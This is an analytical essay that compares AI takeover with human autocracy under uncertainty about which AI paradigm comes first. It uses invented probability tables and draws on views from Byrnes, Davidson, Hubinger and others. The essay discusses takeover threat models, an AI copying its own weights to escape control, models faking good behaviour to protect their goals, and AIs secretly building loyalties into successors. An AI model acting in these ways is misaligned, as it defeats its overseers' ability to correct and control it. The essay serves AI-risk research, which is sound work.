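Even a large contribution from RL would be little evidence about a model's goals. A system trained to find proofs does search for an outcome, but that outcome is a text that a checker accepts, and the search can stop there. Byrnes worries about agents that apply ruthless search to companies, governments and people, and does not object to systems that use it to play chess or design chips.

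Anthropic's chief science officer also writes that the company uses RL to teach models both to solve science problems and to be helpful, honest and harmless (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). How ruthless a model becomes therefore depends partly on the balance between these rewards, as well as on how much RL it receives.

### Whether human-like goals would survive

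Most people pursue goals without becoming ruthless, because affection, shame and habit limit what they do. Commenters on Byrnes's essay suggested that an agent developed by imitating humans might copy these limits along with the goal-seeking, and still want the kinds of outcomes people want.

One of them imagined competent adults who know how to write but can't remember anything for longer than an hour. By taking obsessive notes, and inventing better ways to use them, they might still make new discoveries. They would pursue outcomes without being ruthless, because they would still have human social instincts. A language model with an external memory might be in the same position if it had picked up something like those instincts from text.

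Byrnes replied that language models imitate people at a moment in time but not the way people change. In his example, Joe spends a month learning category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. A model can imitate Joe before or after that month. If it read the diaries of a thousand such students, it would learn category theory and all the usual misunderstandings. Byrnes doesn't think it would learn how to make sense of an entirely new subject, so its further progress would have to come from something other than imitation.

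Byrnes imagines language models sealed in a box, developing science by themselves for centuries. The models could store their discoveries as textbooks in their working memory, but he thinks today's models cope badly with large amounts of unfamiliar, interconnected material. More likely, they would update their own weights, and they would then need a rule for choosing which new ideas to keep. Byrnes expects their mistakes to accumulate if they keep whatever seems right, while keeping what works would gradually dilute what they had learned from people.

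Suppose each round of learning replaces a fraction d of whatever shapes the system's behaviour, regardless of its origin. After n rounds, dilution leaves (1 − d)ⁿ of the original influence of human text. If d is 5%, about half remains after 14 rounds and less than 1% after 100.

But a system that cared about honesty could judge new ideas partly by whether they were honest, and teach itself habits that preserved honesty. The value could then remain even after the original text disappeared from its training. Selection for what works would then remove only the values that made the system less successful. Kindness to people might well be one of them, since it uses resources and people would have nothing to do with success inside the box.

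As an imperfect comparison, people have for several centuries selected scientific ideas largely by what works, and they still love their children. Byrnes could answer that genes give each generation the same innate drives, whereas no part of a language model stays fixed in this way as it learns. Developers could try to provide a similar stabilising influence, for example by mixing human text into every round of training or penalising drift from an earlier model. It is unknown whether this would work for long in a system much cleverer than its developers.

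Dilution also takes many rounds, and a takeover might happen after only a few. Byrnes's argument therefore applies much more strongly to the distant future of a self-improving AI than to the first system able to seize power, unless developers had already let that first system learn by itself for a long time.

### Language models as designers of the next paradigm

A language model might invent a different paradigm. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) summarises the finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*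 (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times.

Cotra thinks the effect on researchers must be much larger than twofold to double the overall pace of progress. Computing power also drives progress, so software research has to go perhaps two to three times faster. Software research itself depends on experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally, Cotra calculates that effective labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this guess to about tenfold because new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

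The evidence is hard for outsiders to judge, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. A post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread that began in 2024) also suggests another cause for Anthropic's doubling of pace. OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling in 2024, when large-scale RL for reasoning arrived and AI agents were too weak to help much. Anthropic's may be the same event, a year or so later. Tom Davidson is more persuaded. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, though he still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow it down later.

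If AI systems come to design their successors, human values could be passed on in more than one way. A new language model would learn from human text directly, whatever its designer wanted. It would also learn from text written by older models, and could pick up their habits without anyone noticing. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, even though the lists contained nothing about birds. The effect largely disappeared when the two models did not share the same starting network, so this kind of inheritance would probably not survive a change of paradigm.

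A designer could also pass on its values deliberately. Any AI with long-term goals would have a reason to build a successor that shared them, since a successor with other goals might work against it. But if the successor were an RL agent trained from scratch, the designer would face the same unsolved problem as human engineers, who don't know how to write a reward function that reliably gives an agent a particular goal. METR's results give some reason for concern, because models that are better at checkable tasks than at judgment could find a more powerful learning algorithm well before they could tell what the resulting agent cared about.

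The designer might also not try to pass on human values. A company would probably ask for a more capable system and reward the model for delivering one, and a model with a strong drive to finish tasks could build it without considering what the new system would want. A model that did consider this might refuse, or secretly build its own loyalties into the new system. People who want human values to last might welcome a refusal but would have good reason to fear hidden loyalties.

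### The paradigm at the moment of takeover

For the inheritance argument, the paradigm in place when an AI takes power matters more than the one that eventually proves best. Suppose an AI descended from language models seized decisive power in 2029, and agents trained from scratch would otherwise have overtaken it in 2032. The AI in power would decide whether to build those agents and what to reward them for. Its wants, including any it had inherited from people, would shape the future even though its paradigm was inferior.

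Language models might instead come first and transform the economy, and still be under human control when a stronger kind of agent appeared and took over. Premise 1 would then have been true of the first transformative AI, but the future would depend on an AI that had learned nothing from human text.

An AI that arrives early will have lasting influence only if it can keep its values stable and control its successors. After a takeover, it might keep learning by itself for centuries, much like the models in Byrnes's box. If it had no serious rivals, it could protect itself by learning slowly and testing each successor for as long as it liked. If several AI systems still shared power, each would face pressure to adopt a stronger design before it knew what values that design would produce.

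## Comparing AI takeover with human autocracy when the paradigm is uncertain

Nobody knows which paradigm will be in place if an AI seizes power, so a comparison with human autocracy can't rest on what language models are like. In the best-known comparison, Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Much of the disagreement that followed was about how developers would train future AI.

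### Davidson's case that a human ruler might be worse

Davidson begins by arguing that future AI systems will probably, on average, live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person does. One reader of the Forethought essay collected experiments on this. In a prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people in laboratory studies. But when successive generations of models played a game about helping others, those based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became cooperative, while those based on GPT-4o ended up refusing to help each other. The reader also pointed out that the models had no money at stake and no use for it, so they may have looked more generous than they would be with something to lose.

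Davidson also thinks people are more likely than AI systems to do evil on purpose, out of sadism or revenge. An AI with strange goals might have no interest in making people suffer, and developers will try not to reward cruelty.

His other main reason is that an AI able to seize power would have to be extremely competent, so he expects it to avoid disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats from a rival. He considers this a very big advantage, though a human ruler who followed good AI advice could avoid the same mistakes.

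### What a takeover would reveal about the one who seized power

Davidson compares the people and AIs that would seize power rather than the average of each group, because neither a typical person nor a typical AI would do so. In the Forethought version of his essay, he pictures two bell curves, one for humans and one for AIs, showing how good an agent's values might be by human standards. The AI curve has a higher average but is wider, because we know much less about the values of future AI than about the range of human values. He then marks how bad an agent's values would have to be for it to seize power, and looks only at the part of each curve below that line.

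Some invented scores show how this can reverse the ranking. Suppose human values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, while AI values have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. Suppose also that every agent scoring below −2 seizes power. For a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the average score below a line t is

μ − σ × φ(a) ÷ Φ(a), with a = (t − μ) ÷ σ,

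where φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the share of the curve below a. The people who seize power average −2.4 and the AI systems average −3.6, although the AI systems had the better average before this selection.

Davidson then corrects his own picture by pointing out that even an agent with excellent values has a reason to want power. Whether it tries to take power therefore depends more on its respect for the law, property and other people's freedom than on its long-term goals. So an AI takeover would be strong evidence that training for corrigibility had failed, but only moderate evidence that the AI had bad values. Corrigibility might be hard to instil for reasons that don't apply to kindness.

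This correction can reverse the ranking again. Let r be the correlation between how good an agent's values are and how much it respects such rules, and suppose that agents who seize power are two standard deviations below average in their respect for the rules. Their expected score for values is then μ − 2rσ. If r is 0.7 for people and 0.3 for AI systems, the human rulers score −1.4 and the AI systems −0.8. If r were above 0.4 for AI systems, the human rulers would score higher.

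Davidson thinks people who would seize power are likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy), which is a reason to expect a high r for people. But he adds that such people often mistreat others because it is useful to them, and a ruler with secure power and enormous wealth would have less reason to do so. Hadshar makes a similar point about repression, though she notes that spite and fanaticism would remain and doesn't find the argument especially compelling.

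There are also reasons to expect a fairly high r for AI systems. In one of Matthew Barnett's forum exchanges, another participant pointed out that a takeover is more likely to succeed if the AI is willing to lie, steal and kill. An AI willing to do those things might lack other decent motives too. On the other hand, an AI might take over because it cared about people and thought it could govern better than they did.

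On balance, Davidson leaned towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human autocracy. One reader of the essay found the arguments sound but thought, with significant uncertainty, that they supported the opposite conclusion.

### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. In the discussion under the Forethought essay, he guessed that alignment would be easy enough if developers kept to pretraining and small amounts of RLHF, but he didn't expect them to. He thought that much heavier RL on outcomes, of the kind OpenAI had used for its reasoning model o1, was likely to make alignment much harder.

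Davidson agreed that the difficulty of alignment affects the chance of an AI takeover. He asked whether Hubinger thought it also affected how bad a takeover would be, which was the subject of the essay. Hubinger replied that it affects both, because the harder alignment is, the more likely an AI is to have values that lead it to take over, and the worse those values are likely to be.

If Hubinger is right, the paradigms most likely to produce a takeover also produce the worst ones, so a single estimate of how bad a takeover would be won't work for every paradigm. Davidson's caveat about automated training tasks supports this, since he expects such training to make AI less kind.

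Another reader took the more pessimistic view that training can't select for good goals in an AI capable enough to fake them. On this view, we would learn almost nothing new about an AI's values from a takeover, because we should already have expected them to be bad. A low r is therefore reassuring only if AIs' values are good on average.

In November 2025, Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models were fairly well aligned. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would want after ideal reflection, he would probably pick Claude, though he thought it would be close. This gives some support to Davidson's view of averages, though Hubinger disagrees with him about the future.

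He also separated three ways training could go badly wrong. At the start of 2024, he put the chance of a catastrophic problem at 5–10% from pretraining alone, 10–15% from RL that accidentally selects a bad character among those learned in pretraining, and 20–25% from large amounts of RL on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. By late 2025, he had lowered the figure for pretraining to 1–5%. He still worried most about RL on long tasks, and thought developers had hardly begun to do it in earnest.

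Hubinger thinks that a little RL mostly brings out a character the base model already had, while enough RL on long tasks, such as running a company for years, could create an agent with long-term goals of its own. Such an agent would have reason to fake good behaviour to protect those goals. If so, treating all language models as one paradigm hides a difference that would matter a great deal after a takeover.

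### Published guesses about the value of an AI takeover

In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a future after an AI takeover would have 10–30% of the value of one under human control. He put the chance of such a takeover at about 25%. In another exchange, when GPT-4 was the usual example of a capable model, he wrote that human control was "perhaps 4x better", which would make an AI-controlled future about 25% as valuable as a human-controlled one.

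Barnett also gave figures in the 2023 discussion, though he said he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers. He assigned a value of 100% to aligned AI built immediately and 15% to unaligned AI built immediately. If people waited a century, he put aligned AI at 50% and unaligned AI at 25%. He gives a lot of weight to people alive today and to their communities and relationships, many of which would be gone in a hundred years, so someone who cared only about total well-being in the long-run future could not use his numbers unchanged.

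None of these figures is an estimate for human autocracy. Greenblatt compared AI takeover with human control in general, which would normally leave many people with some influence. He did say his own rule might be three times as good, by his standards, as general human control. But an autocrat would almost certainly be someone else, with different values.

Readers of the Forethought essay disagreed about how much a human ruler would preserve. One argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to go extinct, whereas an AI's goals might lead to extinction. Most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, even if they want those people to cower. Another replied that a dictator might not keep many humans around if AI companions could replace everyone, an option no past ruler has had. Those companions could be funnier, friendlier or more obedient than people.

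They also disagreed about what would happen to the rest of the universe under a dictator. One reader expected a dictator to make life bad nearby but to have few strong wishes about distant galaxies, which might therefore turn out well. Another saw no reason for a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible to leave those galaxies to others rather than store their energy for later use. How good or bad autocracy would be could therefore depend on how a ruler uses resources that no dictator has ever controlled.

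### Averaging over the paradigms that could take over

To value an AI takeover without knowing the paradigm, we can take a weighted average:

expected value of an AI takeover = Σ P(paradigm | takeover) × V(paradigm).

V is the value of the future after a takeover by an AI of a given paradigm, and Σ means adding the results for all the paradigms. P(paradigm | takeover) is the chance that an AI that took over belongs to that paradigm. It equals P(paradigm) × P(takeover | paradigm), divided by the overall chance of a takeover.

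All the numbers in the following example are invented for illustration. A future with neither kind of takeover has a value of 1, a worthless future has a value of 0, and a future under human autocracy has a value of 0.25.

| | Language models | Other paradigms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this paradigm comes first | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of an AI takeover if it does | 10% | 40% |
| Value after an AI takeover | 0.40 | 0.05 |

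Simply weighting the two values by the chance that each paradigm comes first gives 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.295, which would make AI takeover look better than autocracy.

This is a mistake, because it ignores how often each paradigm leads to a takeover. Of 1,000 hypothetical futures, language models come first in 700, and an AI takes over in 70 of those. Other paradigms come first in the remaining 300, and an AI takes over in 120 of those. Other paradigms then account for 63% of the 190 takeovers, even though language models come first more than twice as often. The correct average is 0.37 × 0.40 + 0.63 × 0.05, or about 0.18, so AI takeover now looks worse than autocracy.

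AI takeover and human autocracy are equally good when language models account for 57% of takeovers, since 0.57 × 0.40 + 0.43 × 0.05 is about 0.25. With these takeover rates, language models would need an 84% chance of coming first to reach that share. Someone who thought they were likely to come first, but less than 84% likely, would probably be too optimistic about AI takeover if they judged it by how current chatbots behave.

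The same mistake can happen within a paradigm. Suppose half of the language models had light RL, with a 5% chance of takeover and a value of 0.50 afterwards, while the other half had heavy RL, with a 15% chance and a value of 0.30. The simple averages are still 10% and 0.40. But three quarters of the takeovers by language models would come from the heavily trained half, so the average value after such a takeover would be 0.35. The overall value of an AI takeover would fall from 0.18 to 0.16.

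"Other paradigms" also covers very different systems, from whole brain emulations to agents rewarded only for profit. A more careful calculation would give each its own row.

Greenblatt's 10–30% corresponds to the final 0.18, not to a V in the table, because he was already conditioning on a takeover and presumably averaging over the AI systems he thought might carry one out. The autocracy value of 0.25 falls inside his range, so his estimate doesn't show which outcome is worse.

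### Which danger causes the larger expected loss

The worse outcome may deserve less attention if it is much less likely. Expected loss, which is the chance of an outcome multiplied by the value lost if it happens, is a better guide than severity alone. In the example, the value lost is 0.75 in an autocracy, 0.60 in an AI takeover with language models, and 0.95 in an AI takeover with other paradigms.

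The paradigm also affects the chance of autocracy, because an autocrat needs AI that obeys. Hadshar notes that people who want power may be less willing to use AI to seize it if they fear that the AI will turn on them. Suppose, then, that the chance of autocracy is 12% if language models come first and 5% otherwise.

| | Loss from AI takeover | Loss from human autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language models come first | 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 | 0.12 × 0.75 = 0.09 |
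| Another paradigm comes first | 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 | 0.05 × 0.75 ≈ 0.04 |
| Average, weighted 70% and 30% | 0.156 | 0.074 |

The average loss from AI takeover is about twice the loss from autocracy. Nearly three quarters of the takeover loss comes from paradigms other than language models, which together have only a 30% chance of coming first. With these numbers, autocracy would be the larger concern only for someone who gave language models more than about a 92% chance of coming first.

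The assumption about obedience could be wrong. An ambitious general might overestimate how well an AI obeys, or take the risk because a rival seemed about to do the same. The dangers of AI takeover and human autocracy would then both be high in the same paradigm, and an attempted coup could end in an AI takeover.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change | Value after AI takeover | Value of autocracy | Loss from AI takeover | Loss from autocracy |
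|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.074 |
| Autocracy is worth −1 | 0.18 | −1 | 0.156 | 0.198 |
| Language models have a 90% chance of coming first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.092 | 0.085 |
| Other paradigms have a 10% chance of takeover | 0.295 | 0.25 | 0.071 | 0.074 |
| Value after takeover by other paradigms is 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.126 | 0.074 |

The comparison changes most if the autocrat is cruel. A value of −1 means a future as bad as the best one is good, for example because the ruler keeps enormous numbers of people alive to punish them. At that value, autocracy becomes both the worse outcome and the larger expected loss.

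Autocracy could be the larger loss even if most autocrats were not cruel. If one in six produced a future worth −5 and the rest produced one worth 0.25, the average would be about −0.6, which is just low enough. Davidson's point about sadism and revenge therefore matters a lot, even if few rulers would be that bad. The example leaves out the possibility that a partly aligned AI could also create a future worth less than nothing, perhaps by keeping people alive in conditions they hated.

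When language models have a 90% chance of coming first, an AI takeover is a better outcome than a human takeover but still causes slightly more expected loss, because it is more likely. A person could therefore agree with Davidson that human takeover would be worse and still reasonably spend more effort on preventing AI takeover.

### Measures that help in several paradigms and measures that help in one

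Hedging here means putting some effort into each plausible paradigm instead of only the most likely one. The easiest way to hedge is to choose measures that work whichever paradigm comes first.

Securing model weights, for example, reduces the risk of both human autocracy and AI takeover. Thieves who steal a powerful AI can use it without its developer's safeguards, and an AI that copies its own weights to outside computers can escape its developer's control. One reader of the Forethought essay imagined a company that considers its AI too dangerous to use for research but fails to protect it, and the sort of person or government one would least want to have it then steals it. To prevent coups, Forethought also recommends security that holds even against senior executives, who could otherwise build secret loyalties into an AI or remove its limits for their own use.

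Checks on who commands AI also matter in every paradigm, though they mainly prevent autocracy. Examples are laws on how governments may use AI and arrangements that give several independent institutions access to the strongest systems. But Hadshar warns that government oversight might stop a company from seizing power while making it easier for officials to do so, and that publicity about power grabs could inspire ambitious people to attempt them.

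Outside testing can reduce both dangers. Auditors who look for secret loyalties to a person may also find goals that nobody intended. Forethought lists alignment audits, monitoring and openness about AI abilities among the measures that help against both coups and AI takeover. The principle of outside testing carries over between paradigms better than the methods do, since auditors would need other tools for an agent that doesn't reason in words.

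Some measures reduce one danger and increase the other. In a discussion of Forethought's report on coups, one participant argued that if human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, people who work to prevent coups should check carefully whether their measures make AI takeover more likely. On that assumption, a law that lowered the chance of a coup by 1 percentage point would do net harm if it raised the chance of AI takeover by more than 0.1 points. In the illustrative example, the two outcomes are almost equally bad, so the law could raise the chance of AI takeover by about 0.9 points before it did net harm.

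Other measures depend heavily on the paradigm. Curating training text changed how models behaved in the experiments by Tice and colleagues, but it would do little for an agent that learns without text. For that agent, and for a brain-like AI, developers would instead design a reward function. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* notes that caring about others' preferences is possible, since people do it at least a little, but that it may be very hard to turn into a training objective.

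| Measure | Main danger it reduces | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Both | Every paradigm |
| Checks on who commands AI | Human autocracy | Every paradigm |
| Outside testing | Both | Every paradigm, with different tools |
| Curating training text | AI takeover, and autocracy if the AI learns to refuse to help | Language models |
| Designing reward functions | AI takeover | RL agents and brain-like AI |

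Shaping an AI's character currently applies mostly to language models. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue in *The importance of AI character* that an AI's character can affect the chances of autocracy and of AI takeover, as well as the value of the future after a takeover. In one of their examples, a general tells an AI to build a regiment that is loyal only to him. One AI obeys the law itself but has no rule against creating AI that doesn't, so it helps. An AI with a different character recognises the coup, refuses and reports it.

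MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the objection that companies will have little choice about their AI's character. Customers, armies and competitors may all push companies towards obedient AI, and users can work around refusals by splitting a task into harmless-looking parts. But they point out that constitutional crises are rare, so the market will put little direct pressure on how an AI behaves in one.

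Some character traits can also make a takeover less likely but its results worse. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?*, by Mia Taylor, discusses this for the documents in which developers describe how a model should behave. An AI that is impatient and dislikes risk may be less likely to attempt a takeover, but people would probably not want those traits in an AI that controlled the future. Suppose a future without a takeover is worth 1, and such traits cut the chance of takeover from 10% to 8% but the value of the future after one from 0.40 to 0.30. The expected loss would fall from 0.060 to 0.056, so the traits would be slightly better on balance. Taylor thinks that good habits of reflection, such as taking the possibility of moral error seriously, do not involve much of a trade-off.

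She also suggests that if alignment partly fails, a model might keep the values it learned firmly before it could fake good behaviour. It would be more likely to lose values that often reduced its reward, such as honesty about the quality of its own work. But she cautions that a failure would also show that developers had misunderstood how values form, so they should be less confident that they had influenced any of the model's values.

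In the illustrative example, a measure that cut both dangers by a tenth in every paradigm would reduce the total expected loss by 0.023. To match that by preventing AI takeovers alone, work on training text would have to remove 55% of the loss from takeovers by language models. Work on reward functions would have to remove 20% of the loss from takeovers by other paradigms. Measures that work in every paradigm are therefore a good place to start, but a specialised measure can be better if it is effective enough.

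### Observations that should change the weights

The weights on each paradigm should change as evidence comes in. The simplest evidence would be an agent that learned without human text and did valuable work outside games. If such an agent were three times as likely to appear when another paradigm was going to come first, seeing one would lower the odds for language models from 70:30 to 70:90, a probability of 44%. With the other inputs unchanged, the value of an AI takeover would fall from 0.18 to about 0.11. If well-funded attempts to build such agents kept failing while language models improved, the weights should shift toward language models.

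Changes in how developers train language models also matter, even if the systems are still called that. Hubinger mentions Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a small business over a long period. The test itself is harmless, but training models on many tasks like it would reward them for gathering resources and protecting themselves. If companies did this on a large scale, the estimated chance of a takeover by language models should rise, and the estimated value of the future after one should fall.

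Hubinger wrote in 2025 that misaligned models were still easy to catch, because they stated their bad reasons in their written reasoning or behaved like villains from fiction. He expects more capable models to hide bad motives better. If testers found misconduct in a model's internal workings but not in its words, that would therefore be much more worrying than another dramatic blackmail attempt.

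Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports a warning sign of this sort in current models. It attributes much of their misbehaviour to badly designed RL rewards on tasks that are hard to check, and finds that training in good character has not fixed the problem. The essay doesn't interpret the misbehaviour as deliberate sabotage or the pursuit of coherent bad goals, but the misbehaviour is still a reason to assign heavily trained language models a lower value than one would guess from their manners.

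Some observations would mainly be evidence about the risk of human autocracy. It would be very alarming if an audit found a secret loyalty in a widely used model, or if a government trained military AI to obey its leader instead of the law. It would also be a bad sign if one company's internal systems moved far ahead of everyone else's and only a few executives could use them. Evidence that AI is becoming more obedient is harder to interpret, because obedience lowers the risk of AI takeover but may raise the risk of autocracy.

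### The case against hedging

Working on the largest source of expected loss may not reduce the loss most. Suppose a year of work could remove 10% of the loss from takeovers by language models but only 2% of the loss from takeovers by systems built on other paradigms, because nobody yet knows how those systems will work. In the example, the work on language models would reduce expected loss by 0.0042 and the other work would reduce it by 0.0023, although the other paradigms account for more of the loss.

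A commenter on the Forethought essay argued that alignment research makes the most difference in futures where people only just prevent an AI takeover or only just fail to. A takeover that people nearly prevented is more likely to involve an AI with some human values. If those are the takeovers that more research would prevent, they are less terrible than average, and judging the research by the average takeover overstates how much good it does. The commenter added that research might also improve the values of AI systems that take over anyway.

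Timing can be a reason to focus on either language models or another paradigm. If another paradigm is decades away, people could leave most of the work on it until they know more about it and have better AI to help. They could then concentrate on language models, which might take over or help someone else to do so within a few years. But Steven Byrnes expects brain-like AI to become dangerous very soon after it is discovered. If he is right, research on reward functions has to start well before anyone can test it on brain-like AI.

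An employee who chooses the training text for a leading language model has rare influence, which they could waste by switching to work on reward functions for an AI that may never exist. This is an argument against each person hedging, but a field with many researchers can still hedge if they specialise in different paradigms.

Writing "0.156" makes a guess look like a measurement, and readers may remember the figure but forget that someone made it up. The inputs also depend on each other. Someone who learned that alignment was harder than expected would have to revise the chance of takeover, the value of the future after it and the chance of autocracy together, so changing them one at a time can make a conclusion look more stable than it is. A single scale of value also hides moral disagreements, such as whether a comfortable population with no political power has lost most of what matters.

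One safeguard is to repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible inputs and trust only the conclusions that hold throughout. The need to condition on takeover holds for any inputs because it follows from the rules of probability. But the ranking of AI takeover and autocracy changes with fairly small shifts in the weights or in one's view of human cruelty, so it fails this test. More research might narrow the ranges. In 2023, Greenblatt said he had spent about one day comparing AI takeover with human control, and he guessed that the people whose judgment he would trust had spent less than three working years on it in total.
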